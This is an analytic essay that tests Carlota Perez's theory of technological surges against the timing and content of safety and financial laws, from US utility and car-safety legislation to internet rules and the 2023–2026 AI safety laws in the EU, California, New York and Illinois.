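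The Securities Act of May 1933 required companies to register new securities and disclose their finances before selling to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of June 1934 extended disclosure to companies whose shares already traded, put stock exchanges under federal supervision and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In August 1935, the Public Utility Holding Company Act outlawed the holding-company pyramids and gave the SEC power to restructure the industry.

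These laws closely fit Perez's account of a turning point, as does the public anger that helped elect a reforming president. Cudahy and Henderson, like Perez, argue that officials in a boom will not pass or enforce unpopular rules, because nobody "wants to be perceived as an agent of restraint". In 2005, Cudahy and Henderson predicted that governments would neglect their newest rules in the next boom. Congress had already weakened the 1935 Act by then, and its repeal took effect on 8 February 2006 (Melnyk and Lamb, *PUHCA's Gone*, 2006).

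Even for the 1935 Act, some of the political push predates the crash. In 1928 the Senate ordered the Federal Trade Commission to investigate utility holding companies, and the Commission eventually published 84 volumes of evidence. The Act's benefits are also disputable. Mahoney (2012), in *The Public Utility Pyramids*, found that the shares of both the top holding companies and their subsidiaries fell when the bill became more likely to pass and rose when it became less likely. This suggests that ordinary shareholders gained something from the pyramids, but share prices do not measure what the pyramids cost electricity customers.

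None of the three laws made a power line or a generator safer. They pass the timing test and fail the content test.

### Road deaths from the 1920s to the 1960s

The motor car was far more dangerous than electricity. The figures below come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026).

| Year | Deaths | Miles driven | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
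| 1921 | 13,253 | 55 billion | 24.08 |
| 1929 | 29,592 | 198 billion | 14.97 |
| 1934 | 34,240 | 216 billion | 15.88 |
| 1941 | 38,142 | 334 billion | 11.43 |
| 1949 | 30,246 | 424 billion | 7.13 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 737 billion | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 926 billion | 5.50 |

The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives a lower rate for 1923 than the government does, 18.65 against 21.02, but it also shows a steep long-term fall.

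Congress passed no law on how companies should build cars from 1929 to 1943, the years of Perez's American turning point, even though about 476,000 people died on the country's roads in that period. The death rate per mile was higher in 1934 than in 1929, and the government was intervening in many industries. This is evidence against the idea that a turning point makes safety law easier to pass.

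Congress did pass one related law, the Motor Carrier Act of August 1935, which gave the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroad regulator, power over the safety of interstate trucks and buses. Congress was mainly trying to control competition among carriers and included the safety powers as part of that effort. Britain's railway inspectors had gained safety powers in a similar way. A turning point can therefore help safety law indirectly. The Act did not apply to family cars. The other large safety law of the period, the 1938 drug law, followed a mass poisoning.

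### Why Congress left car design alone

Americans had tried to regulate the vehicle during the boom. Planetizen, a planning news site, reports that in 1923, Cincinnati residents angry about children killed by cars proposed a ballot measure to fit every car in the city with a device limiting it to 25 miles an hour. Voters rejected it. The historian Peter Norton argues that the car industry then worked to change how people thought about streets and who was to blame for deaths. Norton calls the 1920s to the 1960s a period of "control", according to the Collaborative Sciences Center for Road Safety's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States*.

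Safety campaigns of the time concentrated on the driver, the police and the road. Herbert Hoover, as Secretary of Commerce, held national conferences in 1924 and 1926, which led to the slogan of the three E's: enforcement, education and engineering. Critics complained that engineering in practice meant the highway. President Harry Truman held another conference in 1946, which produced an Action Program. It covered accident records, traffic codes, licensing, policing, schools, road design and publicity, but not how manufacturers should build cars. Richard Weingroff, a historian at the highway agency, writes in *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety* that Truman told the conference anyone could buy a driving licence for 25 cents at the corner drugstore in some states. As a senator, Truman had tried to pass a federal standard for drivers, but the House of Representatives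 blocked it to defend the states' right to run their own roads.

The falling death rate made this approach look successful. The National Safety Council, which promoted safe driving, calculated that 92,600 people would have died in 1956 at the 1937 rate, compared with the actual number of about 40,000. Streetsblog SF's *How America's Staggering Traffic Death Rate Became Matter of Fact* (2015) summarises work by the researcher Itai Vardi, who lists measuring deaths as a rate among the reasons Americans came to treat them as a matter of fact. The rate was a fair measure of how risky a mile of driving was, but it did not show how many people a better-built car would have saved.

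Car makers also had influence within the safety movement. In 1954 President Eisenhower set up a committee for traffic safety and made Harlow Curtice, the head of General Motors, its chairman. Private bodies linked to the car and insurance industries paid most of its staff's salaries. William Bethea, its executive director until 1961, later said that members never wanted to talk about the vehicle. The National Safety Council faced similar charges and replied that car makers and related industries supplied a little over 14% of the money it spent on traffic accidents in 1965, and that car makers employed 13 of its 201 board members. Those figures make it hard to argue that the industry controlled the Council through money or board seats, though a group that relies on manufacturers' cooperation may avoid offending them even when they provide little funding and hold few seats.

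Congress shared the same assumptions. In 1956, a House subcommittee under Kenneth Roberts, an Alabama Democrat, began hearing from hundreds of experts. Only one of the 19 general recommendations in its January 1957 report dealt directly with vehicle design, and that one was for more research. The subcommittee said it was not ready to recommend any federal regulation of traffic safety. Yet in 1956 Roberts had overcome industry objections to pass a law requiring refrigerators to open from the inside, because children had suffocated in abandoned ones. Car deaths were far more common, but people blamed them on the driver.

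### Crash research and the second collision

Engineers and doctors were meanwhile developing the idea that a car could protect people even when the driver made a mistake. Hugh DeHaven, an American, had survived a collision between two planes while training as a pilot in the First World War, and he concluded that the buckle of his safety belt had caused his worst injuries. In 1942 he founded a research project on injuries in aircraft accidents, and in 1953 he founded another on cars (Gangloff, 2013, *Safety in accidents*). He wanted manufacturers to use data from real crashes to remove the parts that hurt people. Safety researchers came to use the term "second collision" for the moment when passengers hit the inside of the car.

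According to The Henry Ford's *1957 Cornell-Liberty Safety Car*, Cornell University and the insurer Liberty Mutual began joint research in 1951 and built a demonstration safety car in 1957, but most manufacturers believed that safety did not sell cars. Ford had advertised a package of safety features in 1956, but the model sold poorly, and the industry dropped safety from its advertising.

The state of injury research partly explains the delay. In 1935 a willing Congress could have required a few known improvements, such as laminated windscreens, but nobody had the injury data for a broad design standard. By the early 1960s missing data was no longer a good excuse. The death rate then rose 12% between 1961 and 1966, and the number of deaths rose 40%. This was awkward for safety officials, who had spent years citing the falling rate as evidence of progress.

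### Ralph Nader and the 1966 Act

Congress moved in small steps before 1966. A law of August 1964 required the government to buy only cars that met safety standards. The resulting standards covered features such as padded dashboards, seat belt anchorages and dual brakes. An amendment of August 1965 told states to run highway safety programmes, but Congress removed the penalty for states that did not.

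In March 1965, Senator Abraham Ribicoff, a Democrat from Connecticut, opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety. His subcommittee held 11 hearings over a year and questioned 46 witnesses, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). One witness, Daniel Patrick Moynihan of the Labor Department, had written in 1959 that the industry knew how to build safer cars. Moynihan had hired a young lawyer, Ralph Nader, as a part-time consultant. In November 1965 Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, in which he argued that General Motors' Corvair was prone to roll over and attacked the safety movement for blaming the driver, "the nut behind the wheel". He told the senators in February 1966 that there would always be careless and even drunk drivers, so a crashworthy car should be the first priority.

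General Motors had hired private detectives to find something that would discredit Nader. When staff learned that men had followed Nader into a Senate building, the subcommittee's chief counsel, Jerome Sonosky, told Ribicoff, "Senator, I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed" (Weingroff, 2021, *A Moment in Time*). The company's president, James Roche, apologised to the subcommittee on 22 March in front of television cameras.

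The scandal probably strengthened the law but did not prompt it. President Lyndon Johnson had sent Congress a proposal on 2 March, a week before General Motors admitted to the investigation. The administration's bill allowed but did not require the government to set safety standards. Ribicoff pressed for mandatory standards, and the Senate Commerce Committee toughened the bill over industry opposition, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. The Senate passed it by 76 votes to 0 in June and the House by 317 to 0 in August. Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966, along with a companion law on state road programmes.

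The car industry had not collapsed, the country was not in a slump, and Perez's American turning point had ended 23 years earlier. Johnson's 1964 landslide had given Democrats their biggest House majority since 1936, which suggests that an unusually strong majority can help a safety law pass with or without a crash. The Depression had produced the 1936 majority, but that Congress did not regulate car design.

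### Which crash counts for electricity

The 1935 Act is hard to fit to Perez's dates. This major reform of the electricity industry's finances came 40 years after the turning point of electricity's own surge, in 1890–95, and followed the crash of the next surge, led by the car. Perez's 2002 book lists universal electricity supply among the networks of the mass-production age, which gives her some reason to count the Act there. But placing electricity in both surges gives her theory two chances to match the date of the reform.

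| Law | Timing by the technology's own surge | Timing by the 1929 crash | Order | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric Lighting Act 1882 (UK) | Fail | Fail | Fail | Partial pass |
| State utility laws from 1907 | Fail, by 12 years | Fail | Passes in form, 14 years after the crash | Fail: rates and accounts |
| Securities laws of 1933 and 1934 | Not tied to one technology | Pass | Pass | Fail |
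| Holding Company Act 1935 | Fail, by 40 years | Pass | Mixed: inquiry began in 1928 | Fail |
| Motor Carrier Act 1935 | Pass | Pass | Mixed: campaign began in the 1920s | Partial pass: trucks and buses |
| Vehicle Safety Act 1966 | Fail, by 23 years | Fail, by 23 years | Passes in form, 37 years after the crash | Pass |

Counting either turning point for electricity makes the timing test much easier to pass by chance. The steel surge's turning point covers 5 of the 96 years between 1875 and 1971, when Perez's fifth surge began. Adding the American turning point of 1929–43 brings the total to 19, so a law passed in a random year has about a 20% chance of landing in a turning point instead of 5%. Anyone using the theory to forecast therefore has to say in advance which surge a technology belongs to.

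The 1935 Act can be explained more simply without technological surges. Insull's power stations were a mature business by 1929, but he had financed the companies that owned them with the debt and share sales of the 1920s boom. When that boom ended, Congress regulated the companies that had borrowed too much, regardless of how old their technology was. The useful date for financial law is therefore the crash in an industry's own securities. Neither industry's record supports using a crash date for safety law. New York acted on its electric wires in the year people died on them, and Congress took up car design during a boom, when road deaths were rising.

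## The internet after the crashes of 2000 and 2008

The internet industry went through a fall in technology shares that began in March 2000 and a banking collapse in September 2008. Perez treats both crashes as parts of one turning point. Congress answered each with a large law about finance. Legislators in Brussels and London passed most of the rules on the dangers of the internet itself between 2016 and 2023.

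### American rules made during the boom

Congress wrote the internet's basic liability rule just as the boom was starting. In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's message accusing a brokerage of fraud, because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Four years earlier, a federal court had cleared CompuServe, a rival that did not check what people posted. A company therefore ran more legal risk by removing offensive messages than by ignoring them.

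Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote a remedy now known as Section 230. It became part of the Telecommunications Act, which President Bill Clinton signed on 8 February 1996. Under Section 230, a website is not legally the publisher of what its users post, and it keeps that protection even if it takes posts down. The rest of the Act opened telephone markets to competition, and companies borrowed heavily to build new networks.

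This fits Perez's account of an installation period, in which the state steps aside for investors. But the same Act also made it a crime to show indecent material to children online, until the Supreme Court struck that part down in June 1997 on free speech grounds. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission surveyed children's websites and reported that 89% of them collected personal details, mostly without involving parents. That October, Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires a parent's consent before a site collects data from a child under 13. The law protects privacy rather than physical safety, so it is not a safety law in the strict sense, but it addressed a danger of the new technology about 16 months before share prices peaked.

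### The dot-com crash and Sarbanes-Oxley

The Nasdaq Composite stock index fell 78% in 31 months, from a close of 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000 to 1,114.11 on 9 October 2002, according to BenefitsPRO's *Nasdaq reaches for dot com peak* (2013). Over the same period, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 44%, and the Dow Jones industrial average lost 27%. The Nasdaq did not beat its 2000 closing record until 23 April 2015, as Fortune's *Nasdaq surpasses Internet-bubble peak to set new record* (2015) reported, and technology shares in the S&P 500 were still about 21% below their March 2000 level.

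The law that followed the 2000 crash was about accounting. Enron, an energy trading company, had hidden debts in partnerships that it kept off its books, and it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. The House passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002. On 25 June the telephone company WorldCom admitted to misstating $3.8 billion. It had recorded the everyday cost of paying other companies to carry its calls as long-term investments, which spread the cost over many years and turned losses into profits. Three weeks later the Senate passed a stronger bill 97 to 0, and President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July.

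The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set up a board to oversee auditors, stopped them from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, with prison terms for knowingly certifying false ones. The crash probably helped expose the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, which could hide their losses more easily while investors kept lending. This is good evidence for Perez's political mechanism, but the Act did not change how WorldCom ran its network or what anyone could do online.

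A few smaller laws of those years did concern the internet. The EU adopted a directive on privacy in electronic communications in July 2002, and Congress passed a law on junk email in December 2003. The European Commission had proposed the directive in July 2000, before most investors knew that the boom was over, to update rules from 1997.

### The banking collapse and Dodd-Frank

The crash of 2008 began in housing finance. Banks had bundled risky mortgages into securities, and the insurer AIG had sold contracts promising to pay if such securities failed. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September, and the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion the next day. No regulator had tracked AIG's contracts, and no agency had the legal power to close such a firm in an orderly way.

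President Barack Obama's administration proposed new rules in June 2009, and the House passed a bill that December without a single Republican vote. In April 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission accused the bank Goldman Sachs of misleading buyers of a mortgage investment, and within two weeks Senate Republicans stopped blocking debate. Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010. It created a procedure for winding up large financial firms, moved many contracts of the type AIG had sold into supervised markets, restricted banks' trading with their own money and set up a consumer protection bureau for loans.

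Each provision addresses a failure of 2008, and none deals with the internet. Congress did not narrow Section 230's protection until April 2018, after a Senate investigation found that the advertising site Backpage had knowingly helped people sell children for sex.

### Snowden and the EU data protection law

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012 to replace a 1995 directive. Companies would have to get people's explicit consent to collect their data, and regulators could fine them up to 2% of their worldwide income. The final version raised the maximum to 4%.

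*How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018) follows the bill through the European Parliament. American technology companies hired former politicians to argue against it, including the head of Facebook's team, who had been a member of the Parliament for 15 years. By May 2013 the committee in charge had received more than 3,000 amendments and postponed its vote. Jan Albrecht, the Green member steering the bill, told a reporter that Parliament was in danger of weakening the existing law. On 6 June the commissioner responsible, Viviane Reding, promised only that protection would not drop below the 1995 level.

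The next day, newspapers published the first documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. They described PRISM, a programme through which the agency collected data from Microsoft, Google, Facebook and other companies. Conservative members who had been working to soften the bill now wanted to add a clause against American surveillance. The committee approved a strengthened text by 48 votes to 1, and the full Parliament passed it on 12 March 2014 by 621 votes to 10, according to Hunton's *European Parliament Adopts Draft General Data Protection Regulation* (2014). Members voted on it together with the report of their own inquiry into mass surveillance, as DW's *Vote on privacy package* (2014) described. The member governments took two more years to agree, and the EU adopted the regulation in April 2016.

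Rossi explains the change with political scientist Pepper Culpepper's theory. When few voters follow an issue, politicians rely on companies for expertise and hope that a healthy economy will win them re-election. Once many voters care, politicians look for advice elsewhere, and companies lose influence. To measure attention, Rossi counted articles on internet privacy in two leading newspapers from each of the EU's five largest countries, and found that Snowden's revelations tripled coverage.

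Rossi's count includes any article containing the words "internet" and "privacy", so reports about the spying itself raised the total even if they never mentioned the bill. The committee had also not voted before the leaks, so nobody can know what it would have passed without them. His case rests more on the fact that several advisory committees had already taken the companies' side, and that officials on both sides of the argument described a reversal.

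Other researchers reached a similar conclusion by different methods. Laurer and Seidl (2020), in *Regulating the European data-driven economy*, mapped which participants in the debate made the same arguments and how those groups shifted, and concluded that the disclosures kept the law from being weakened. Kalyanpur and Newman (2019), in *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox*, argue that public attention weakens foreign companies in particular, because EU institutions worry about appearing to serve them. These studies all examine the same law, so their agreement is stronger evidence about the GDPR than about regulation in general.

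Laurer and Seidl, however, trace the bill not to Snowden but to data protection bodies that had been strengthening their allies inside the Commission since the 1990s. Like the railway inspectors before the Armagh collision, these bodies had a remedy ready when the crisis came. The remedy fit the problem less closely this time, since Snowden had exposed spying by governments and the bill mainly restricted companies. The head of one industry association complained that Reding was confusing the two issues.

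In Rossi's account, the financial crisis mostly helped the companies. An American official warned members of the Parliament that the law would hurt the economy and eliminate jobs, and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU asked them to keep Europe "a desirable place to do business". High unemployment in Europe made these arguments strong, and they worked until the leaks.

### Platform laws in Brussels and London

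The EU's next two laws, both from 2022, concerned the largest online companies. The Digital Markets Act is a competition law that replaced much of the Commission's case-by-case work with a list of things that dominant platforms may not do. Between 2017 and 2019 the Commission had fined Google about €8 billion in three cases, each of which took years. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, take steps to reduce them and pay for independent audits. It kept the EU's own version of Section 230, which dated from 2000.

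No study of these laws is as detailed as Rossi's. One influence was the wish for "digital sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology companies. *Sending Signals or Building Bridges* (2024) points out that the term is vague enough to suit different political programmes, so it can hold a broad coalition together. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, also leaked internal research in 2021 on the harm that the company's products did to teenagers, and testified to the Parliament that November.

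Both laws fail the order test if the 2022 decline in share prices counts as the crash, because the Commission proposed them in December 2020, when technology shares were rising fast. Negotiators settled the laws in spring 2022, after the Nasdaq had begun to drop in November 2021. The index lost about a third of its value in 2022.

Britain's Online Safety Act comes closest to a safety law. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, killed herself in November 2017 after seeing a large amount of online material about suicide and self-harm. Her father spoke publicly about it in January 2019, and in April the government published a plan for a legal duty of care. The plan was rewritten several times under four prime ministers. In September 2022 a coroner concluded that online content had contributed to Molly's death, and the bill became law on 26 October 2023. Platforms must assess and reduce the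 risk of illegal content and keep children away from material that encourages suicide or self-harm. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

The table scores these laws against two datings of the turning point. *From long waves to great surges* (Perez, 2015) dates it to 2000–03 and then from 2008 to an unknown year. The other dating is based on the assumption that it ended for good in 2003.

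| Law | Timing on Perez's dates | Timing if the turning point ended in 2003 | Order | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's privacy law 1998 (US) | Fail | Fail | Fail | Partial pass: privacy |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act 2002 (US) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail: accounting |
| Dodd-Frank Act 2010 (US) | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail: banking |
| GDPR 2016 (EU) | Pass | Fail | Mixed: officials' campaign began in the 1990s | Partial pass: privacy |
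| Digital Markets Act 2022 (EU) | Pass | Fail | Passes in form, 14 years after 2008 | Fail: competition |
| Digital Services Act 2022 (EU) | Pass | Fail | Passes in form, 14 years after 2008 | Partial pass |
| Online Safety Act 2023 (UK) | Pass | Fail | Passes in form, 15 years after 2008 | Pass |

### Why Perez thinks the golden age has not come

Perez offers an explanation for why neither crash led to a full rebuilding of institutions. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates sharply after the 2000 crash, Perez writes, and the authorities added more money to the system following the attacks of 11 September 2001, which kept the recession short. China and the former Soviet countries had also opened to trade. They gave Western companies new customers, and their cheap goods made Western wages go further, so businesses did not face the collapse in demand that usually makes them accept reform.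 The exporting countries then lent much of their earnings to the United States, which fed the housing bubble. The public scandals involved industrial companies, so Congress aimed Sarbanes-Oxley at managers and left finance alone.

In 2009 Perez wrote that there was "little doubt" that the 2008 crash was likely to bring the reforms that had not followed the crash of 2000, though she warned that financiers would resist strongly. By 2025 she had concluded that governments had responded to both crashes with "free money to continue the casino", as she told Lebdioui. She described the EU's Green Deal and the American climate law of 2022 as isolated patches on an old framework. She named world debt, climate disasters and the chaos that populist leaders create as possible triggers for larger change.

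Perez does not count Dodd-Frank as successful reform, which is odd for such a large law. Her reason is that the financial sector kept serving its own interests. She told strategy+business that after 2008 banks stopped lending to ordinary businesses, which they saw as risky, and speculated in bonds and derivatives instead. For her, reform has succeeded only when investment turns back to production and most people share in the gains. This is a reasonable standard for a historian, but it means that someone living through a turning point cannot tell from the laws alone whether it is ending.

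### Ben Thompson's earlier golden age

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, proposes the rival dating, in which deployment filled the two decades after the dot-com crash. His evidence is that more than four billion people now use the internet, that some of the period's best investments were large established companies, which Perez calls production capital, and that venture capital became a routine business with a well-known method. Thompson adds that the American state aligned itself with the technology, though not in a way Perez would welcome. The Patriot Act of 2001 widened electronic surveillance, and Snowden later revealed how far the companies were involved in it. Thompson cites two signs that the surge had since reached maturity. TikTok gained a billion users in three years, and the biggest companies had more profit than they could find places to invest and spent their time fighting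 legislators and courts.

Much of the disagreement between Thompson and Perez is about what a golden age is. If it means that a technology has spread to almost everyone, Thompson is right. Perez also requires widely shared prosperity, and the income figures she cites support her, since the richest Americans' share of income was about as high just before 2007 as just before 1929.

Thompson's dating has the advantage of putting the European and British internet rules 13 to 20 years after the turning point, when a few firms dominated and almost every family used their products. Congress passed its car safety law at a similar stage, 23 years after the turning point of the mass-production surge. If the similarity is more than coincidence, a technology's presence in ordinary life is the useful predictor of regulation, and the crash has little to do with it.

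### A turning point with no end date

The timing test is as weak for internet laws as for the current surge as a whole. Perez's turning point covers 23 of the 31 calendar years from 1996, when Section 230 was enacted, to 2026, so a law enacted in a random year of that period would meet the test about three times out of four. All earlier turning points were shorter, so they do not help estimate when the present one will end.

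Perez would answer that she never promised a timetable. In her 2015 article she finds regularity in the type of process and much less in dates or durations, and she notes that surges have lasted from under 40 years to more than 60. This defends her account of past surges but makes it less useful for forecasting. In 2012 she wrote that the world was at a crucial turning point, and she described it the same way 13 years later, when the new rules had still not arrived.

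The theory does not even settle which phase the world is in now. *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (The Irish Times, August 2025) placed AI in the "manic installation phase" and quoted Perez as saying she had never seen a golden age without a crash. In her interview with Lebdioui, published that October, she said that the world was at the turning point. The theory implies that safety laws should be rare in the installation phase and common at the turning point. Perez also told strategy+business, around 2017, that a third crash was plausible, so a new slump could count as the end of a boom or as another stage of the old crisis.

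One can still make a forecast by replacing the open-ended turning point with a fixed number of years after each crash. Sarbanes-Oxley came 28 months after the Nasdaq's peak and Dodd-Frank 22 months after Lehman's failure, so three years would cover both. Reforms took longer in the 1930s, when Congress passed the Holding Company Act almost six years after the October 1929 crash. A generous window would therefore be six years after each crash, which covers about 12 of the 31 years since 1996. The European Parliament's vote on data protection in March 2014 falls within one of these windows, but it followed nine months of headlines about Snowden. The EU and Britain enacted all four of their laws outside the six-year windows. Four laws are too few to show that a crash delays rules on technology, but nothing in their timing suggests that a crash speeds them up.

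## AI safety laws made during the investment boom, 2023 to 2026

Investment in AI grew quickly from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, until the autumn of 2026, without a crash in AI shares. During this period the European Union, California, New York and Illinois each enacted an AI safety law. If AI is a surge of its own, these were installation years, when such laws should have been rare. The European, Californian and New York laws were weaker than the versions their supporters first wanted, and Congress had enacted nothing comparable by 2 November 2026, the day before the midterm elections.

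### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT. Its draft sorted AI systems by purpose, banning a few uses and putting duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants. The model behind ChatGPT had no single purpose, so the European Parliament began to push for rules on the model itself, regardless of what people built with it.

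By autumn 2023, the Parliament and Spain, which chaired the talks for the member governments, wanted the strictest duties for the most capable "foundation models". Their plan included testing before release and outside audits afterwards (Verfassungsblog, 2023). On 10 November, Germany, France and Italy rejected the plan and the talks stalled. Meyer (2023) reported in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the three governments wanted model makers to regulate themselves. Under their proposal, the law would have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model it runs on.

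Germany and France had national companies to protect. SAP and Bosch had invested in Germany's Aleph Alpha, and Cédric O, President Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until 2022, led the lobbying for France's Mistral. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) attributes the Act's exceptions for open-source models largely to pressure from the three governments. They worried mainly about the lead of American companies. Competition with China mattered less to them than it later did to Washington.

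Europe's creative industries lobbied for regulation because they wanted to know whose work AI models had been trained on. Negotiators also had a deadline, since a new Parliament would take over after the June 2024 elections. In December 2023 they agreed on duties for "general-purpose AI models" but did not require outside audits. Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The law entered into force that August.

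Under the EU's AI Act, every maker of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. These risks include chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

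The model duties applied from August 2025, but the European Commission could not punish a breach until 2 August 2026. It can now demand access to a model and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can also ask a company to withdraw a model from the market, though officials say they prefer to start with "technical compliance dialogues". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 on its compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team.

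### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The EU has since delayed a different part of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package to simplify EU digital laws. Parliament approved the AI part on 16 June 2026, and the member governments approved it on 29 June. Duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

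In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the member governments presented the change as a step towards "a more competitive European Union". This fits Perez's view that restraint is unpopular in a boom. But officials also had a practical reason. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines for these in April and August 2025. The bodies had published one standard by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated that month. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also cites member states' delays in setting up their supervisory bodies.

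Critics attacked the delay from both sides. Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch told Euronews (2025) that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act overregulates, and in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) she called the changes "more cosmetic than real".

The omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it did not directly affect enforcement against the makers of general-purpose models. So the EU relaxed its rules for uses like lending and hiring but kept the rules closest to AI safety regulation on schedule.

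### California's vetoed bill and its successor

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 calculations, a scale that no company had publicly reached. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure.

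Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Project Action and Encode Justice. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk and the actors' union. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, along with several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that the bill would drive engineers out of the state and that national security was a federal matter. Other critics expected the bill to discourage American companies from publishing open models and so leave that market to Chinese companies.

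Wiener made large concessions in August 2024, after a letter from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalties, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The bill passed both houses by roughly three to one.

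Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, writing that a law based on models' size and cost could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. That month he signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills, including several on deepfakes. The legislature's votes show that a strong safety bill could win majorities during a boom, but an industry with so much influence in the state needed to persuade only the governor to stop it.

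Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, around those recommendations. He dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its rule against unsafe releases and, late in the session, removed outside audits as well. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and OpenAI and Meta opposed it much less strongly than they had opposed SB 1047. Newsom signed it exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047.

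SB 53 requires companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

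Much of this was already common practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks of this kind. The largest developers had already paid much of the cost, like the British railways that fitted better brakes before Parliament required them in 1889. The new burden therefore fell mainly on AI companies that had been slower to act.

### New York and Illinois

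In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by two Democrats, assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes. The version it passed still banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul, who had until the end of the year to decide, proposed replacing most of the text with that of California's law. After compromising with the sponsors, she signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it in 2026.

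| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) | RAISE as passed | RAISE, final terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Yes | Yes, published | Yes, published with redactions | Yes, published |
| Ban on unsafe release | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Largest fines | Share of the model's training cost | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

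The final New York law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, which makes it stronger than SB 53 in that respect. However, it drops the sponsors' release ban and cuts their proposed fines by nine-tenths. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Opponents of AI regulation had organised nationally by then. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million. It chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. Any politician considering a similar bill could see that the fund might target them too, but Hochul still signed Bores's bill.

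Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the first major laboratory to endorse the act and has backed successively stronger bills from state to state. OpenAI prefers that states adopt a common baseline, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". Because the largest companies were divided, governors could sign a safety law and still point to industry support.

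### The fight over state laws

Republicans in Congress tried to stop the states from regulating AI before the states had done much. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Donald Trump's tax and spending bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money. Supporters said fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China.

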